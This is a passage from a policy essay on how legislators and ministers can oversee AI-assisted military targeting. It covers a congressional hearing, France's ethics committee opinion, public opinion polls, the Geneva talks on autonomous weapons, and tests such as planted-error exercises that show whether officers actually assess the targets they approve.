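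The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, none identified as a Pentagon representative. The commission cannot write legislation. The hearing could publicise a weakness in the Pentagon's assurance, but it was poorly placed to find out how a particular headquarters worked.

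The armed services committees have more power. The Senate committee's draft defence act for 2027 would write the phrase about human judgment into law. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome such steps but argue that important gaps in civilian protection remain. In October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged members to put strong limits into the same act. A month later Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, proposed what members should ask officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Such questions may be more useful than another general standard, since legislators still do not know how officers apply the existing one.

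### France's line between two kinds of weapon

Before deciding on autonomy in lethal weapons, France sought advice from its defence ethics committee, which is made up of civilians and military officers. The committee gave its opinion to the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, in April 2021. Parly had already said in 2019 that France would not let a fully autonomous machine beyond human control decide who lives or dies.

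The committee advised France to give up fully autonomous weapons, which it described as able to change their own rules of operation, including those for attacking targets, and to act without any assessment of the situation by military command. It accepted "partially autonomous" weapons, to which commanders assign tasks such as identifying and attacking targets within limits of time, space and circumstance. The conditions for using these weapons are known as the five Cs: command, control, competence, compliance and confidence.

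This gives a minister something clearer to approve than the British promise. She can ask whether a weapon can change its own rules, and whether a commander assessed the situation before releasing it. It covers competence as well as legal compliance, so poor user training is a reason to withhold approval.

France has given up very little by rejecting weapons that rewrite their own rules of engagement, since few commanders would want one. A drone that hunts rocket launchers could still be acceptable if a commander sets its task, area and time limit. French voters who heard that their country had rejected "killer robots" might not realise that it could still buy a weapon that picks its own targets. The committee's opinion is also only advice, so a later minister could accept more autonomy.

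### What the public says it will accept

Politicians on both sides appeal to public opinion, but poll answers depend a good deal on the question asked. Krause cites an Ipsos poll from early 2021 that asked, "How do you feel about the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems in war?" In Britain, 56.3 per cent of respondents were strongly or somewhat opposed. Opponents most often gave moral reasons, followed by a lack of accountability, fear of technical failure and a belief that such weapons were illegal. Britons generally trusted their armed forces, so this opposition does not seem to reflect a broader dislike of the military.

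Early surveys also found widespread American opposition to autonomous weapons, but Michael Horowitz showed in 2016 that it shifted easily. Opposition to the United States developing these weapons fell by nearly 20 percentage points when people read that other countries were developing them, and by about ten points when the question presented them as a military necessity.

| What the question describes | Effect on opposition |
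|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons in war (Britain, 2021) | 56.3 per cent opposed |
| Autonomous weapons as a military necessity (United States, 2016) | About 10 points lower than without this description |
| Foreign rivals also developing them (United States, 2016) | Nearly 20 points lower than without this description |

Horowitz's results show that people weigh the circumstances, as Lushenko's officers did. They don't show that the public objects only to a frightening phrase and will drop its objection once someone explains the facts, because both of his descriptions gave people a reason to want the weapon. An equally concrete question about a drone attacking a bread queue might well increase opposition. The results also don't establish which circumstances a minister should treat as the real ones.

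The polls also predate the widespread use of chatbots and the war with Iran. Their questions were about weapons that attack without human intervention, so the answers cannot show whether voters accept a person approving a thousand targets that software has proposed. A better poll would describe that arrangement, including the time per target and the error rate. Half the respondents would also read about a strike that saved soldiers, and the other half about one that killed a family.

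### Whether politicians understand what they approve

Researchers have questioned officers, cadets and the public in some detail, but almost nobody seems to have surveyed national legislators about automated targeting. The nearest study may be Horowitz and Kahn's 2021 survey of 690 local officials in the United States about uses of AI such as self-driving cars and surgery. Because these officials do not authorise wars, we know very little about whether the politicians who do can tell a decision-support system from an autonomous weapon, or what error rate they think they have accepted.

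No regular course on how to scrutinise a targeting system seems to be publicly available to ministers or legislators, though governments may brief them privately. Stanford University runs a general AI course for congressional staff, and Britain's Armed Forces Parliamentary Scheme lets members of Parliament spend time with military units, but neither is designed to teach this.

During the UN talks in Geneva in August and September 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute ran four workshops for diplomats before the day's meetings. Delegates worked through realistic cases of autonomous weapons in war and the legal questions they raised, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A defence committee could do the same in a morning. Its members might start with the warehouse and its score of 84, decide whether they would want it struck, and only then learn that 40 per cent of buildings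 with similar scores hold rockets. They would then know to ask about the threshold.

Governments have promised training that could cover some politicians. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched, calls on states to train "personnel who use or approve the use of military AI capabilities" so that they understand what the systems can and cannot do. It separately calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses. The word "approve" extends the training beyond operators, and the declaration covers decision support as well as weapons. But "personnel" more naturally describes officers and civil servants than elected ministers. The declaration is also voluntary and has no inspectors.

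### The training clause in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Their December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), calls for appropriate guidance, training and instructions for operators and "those in the responsible chain of command". Under the draft, states should limit automation bias, provide displays that people can understand, and train personnel in what a weapon's autonomous functions can do in expected conditions.

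In the United States, the defence secretary is in the chain of command, between the president and the heads of the combatant commands, so the draft, read literally, would require Hegseth to take a course. It would not cover legislators, who are outside the chain.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed training and other measures that help users understand a weapon, but insisted that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control. Training can't supply this control if the operator has no time or means to intervene.

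The drafts had weakened on human control even before the final session. A November 2024 version included a ban on using autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft describes such judgement and control as needed for compliance with the law, and lists measures that states "should" take to ensure it. A state could fail to take one of these measures and argue that it had broken no rule.

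The experts adopted their final report by consensus in early September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington sought flexibility on human judgment. The final report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), negotiators removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design and development. Human Rights Watch does not list training among the deletions, and the group's chair said the report still required that people be able to understand a weapon's expected effects. But training someone to understand a weapon is harder if nobody has to make its behaviour predictable or explainable.

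Governments also left with different ideas of what they had agreed. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Türkiye put on record that the references to control and human judgment did not require constant direct human control at every phase. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting, Russia said that states should choose their own forms of control. Britain praised the consensus and asked for a new mandate with broad support. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and wanted negotiations on a binding protocol.

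The talks clarified what counts as a "specific group of targets", which remains unclear in Washington. The chair recorded that it means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the weapon finds the individual targets, the weapon still counts as autonomous. On this reading, the drone searching for rocket launchers clearly falls within the agreement's subject matter.

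The convention's Review Conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating binding rules, and around 100 countries supported such rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

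Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the new mandate lets the experts develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement remained possible. The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier. The training provisions are not currently binding. Even a strong treaty on these terms would cover autonomous weapons but could leave out Maven, whose users need training at least as much.

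### What would show that a human decides

Public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes. A minister can ask for more information, but she has to know what would count as evidence of human involvement. A record that a named officer approved every strike does not prove that anyone assessed the strikes before approving them.

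| | First headquarters | Second headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that officers reviewed | 1,150 | 1,010 |
| Proposals they rejected | 150 | 10 |
| Typical time spent on a file | 9 minutes | 25 seconds |
| Approvals with a check against separate evidence | 700 | 40 |
| Planted errors they caught in an exercise | 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

The minister could tell parliament that humans had made every decision at both headquarters. The low rejection rate at the second headquarters should worry her, but it isn't conclusive, because the software there might make better proposals. The short review time isn't conclusive either.

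The planted errors are the best evidence, because the people running the exercise know which proposals are wrong. Thirty errors is a small sample, so the first headquarters' true rate of catching them could be from about 61 to 92 per cent, and the second's from 2 to 27 per cent. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. Somebody outside the headquarters should choose the errors, since a commander who wants a good score could plant obvious ones. Officers who know they are in an exercise may also take more care than they would in a war.

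The minister would also need to see what happened before the officers opened their files. She could ask who set the threshold, when they last changed it, and what kinds of building the software never shows anyone. She could have an inspector pick 50 approved strikes at random and ask the officer who approved each one what evidence would have led them to refuse. If most cannot answer, they probably exercised little judgement. The inspector should also find out what happened to the last officer who refused a target that their commander wanted.

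Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (not the Geoffrey Corn who proposed procurement responsibility), told Lyngaas that after a mistaken strike, investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output. A minister who saw the exercise results before the strike cannot claim that nobody could have known.

The minister could not publish all of this, because it would show an enemy which errors her staff miss. A small group of legislators with security clearance could still read it. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament already sees secret papers, so a workable model exists. The rest of parliament could receive a less detailed statement, for example one saying whether inspectors had tested every targeting headquarters within a year and how many had failed.

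### Whether oversight costs too much

The main objection to these controls is that they take time, and the enemy may act first. If a rocket launcher will fire in three minutes, a rule that sends the decision to a minister gives it time to fire. Control from above can also make a weapon nearly useless, as it did with Patriot after the 2003 shootings. Soldiers and civilians may die while someone waits for permission, and these deaths are harder to count than those from a mistaken strike.

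The article in War on the Rocks accepts that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at the speed of AI-assisted targeting. It argues that they should redesign that oversight, because restraint keeps voters willing to support a war and allies willing to join it. A lawful strike can still split a coalition, lose the help of local people or end talks that took months to arrange. The article proposes using AI to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

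An AI critic would help with the compound only if someone had told it about the secret talks, which few people would know of. But it could check every target against a list of people and places that need political clearance, in far less than a second. Staffs already keep such lists. A minister could add the enemy commander's name without explaining why, and officers would then have to call for clearance before striking him. The list would have to be current, as the outdated record of the school in Minab shows.

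The claim that restraint wins wars is harder to support, because alliances hold together for many reasons and governments with few scruples have also won wars. The Hawija case is better evidence for a narrower claim, that partners run a political risk on every mission if they cannot find out how the coalition chose its targets. In 2019 the Dutch defence minister faced a vote of no confidence over what her predecessor had told parliament about the 2015 strike. Some partners may decide not to take part in operations that carry this risk.

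How much oversight delays strikes depends on when it takes place. A minister who approves each target individually will slow them down. If she sets a weekly ceiling on total expected civilian deaths, requires her consent before anyone lowers a threshold, and sends inspectors to plant errors during exercises, she adds almost nothing to the time an officer needs for each target. These controls can still reduce the number of strikes, because a headquarters that reaches its ceiling has to stop or ask for a higher one. The minister then has to decide whether the next day's targets are worth the deaths her staff expect.
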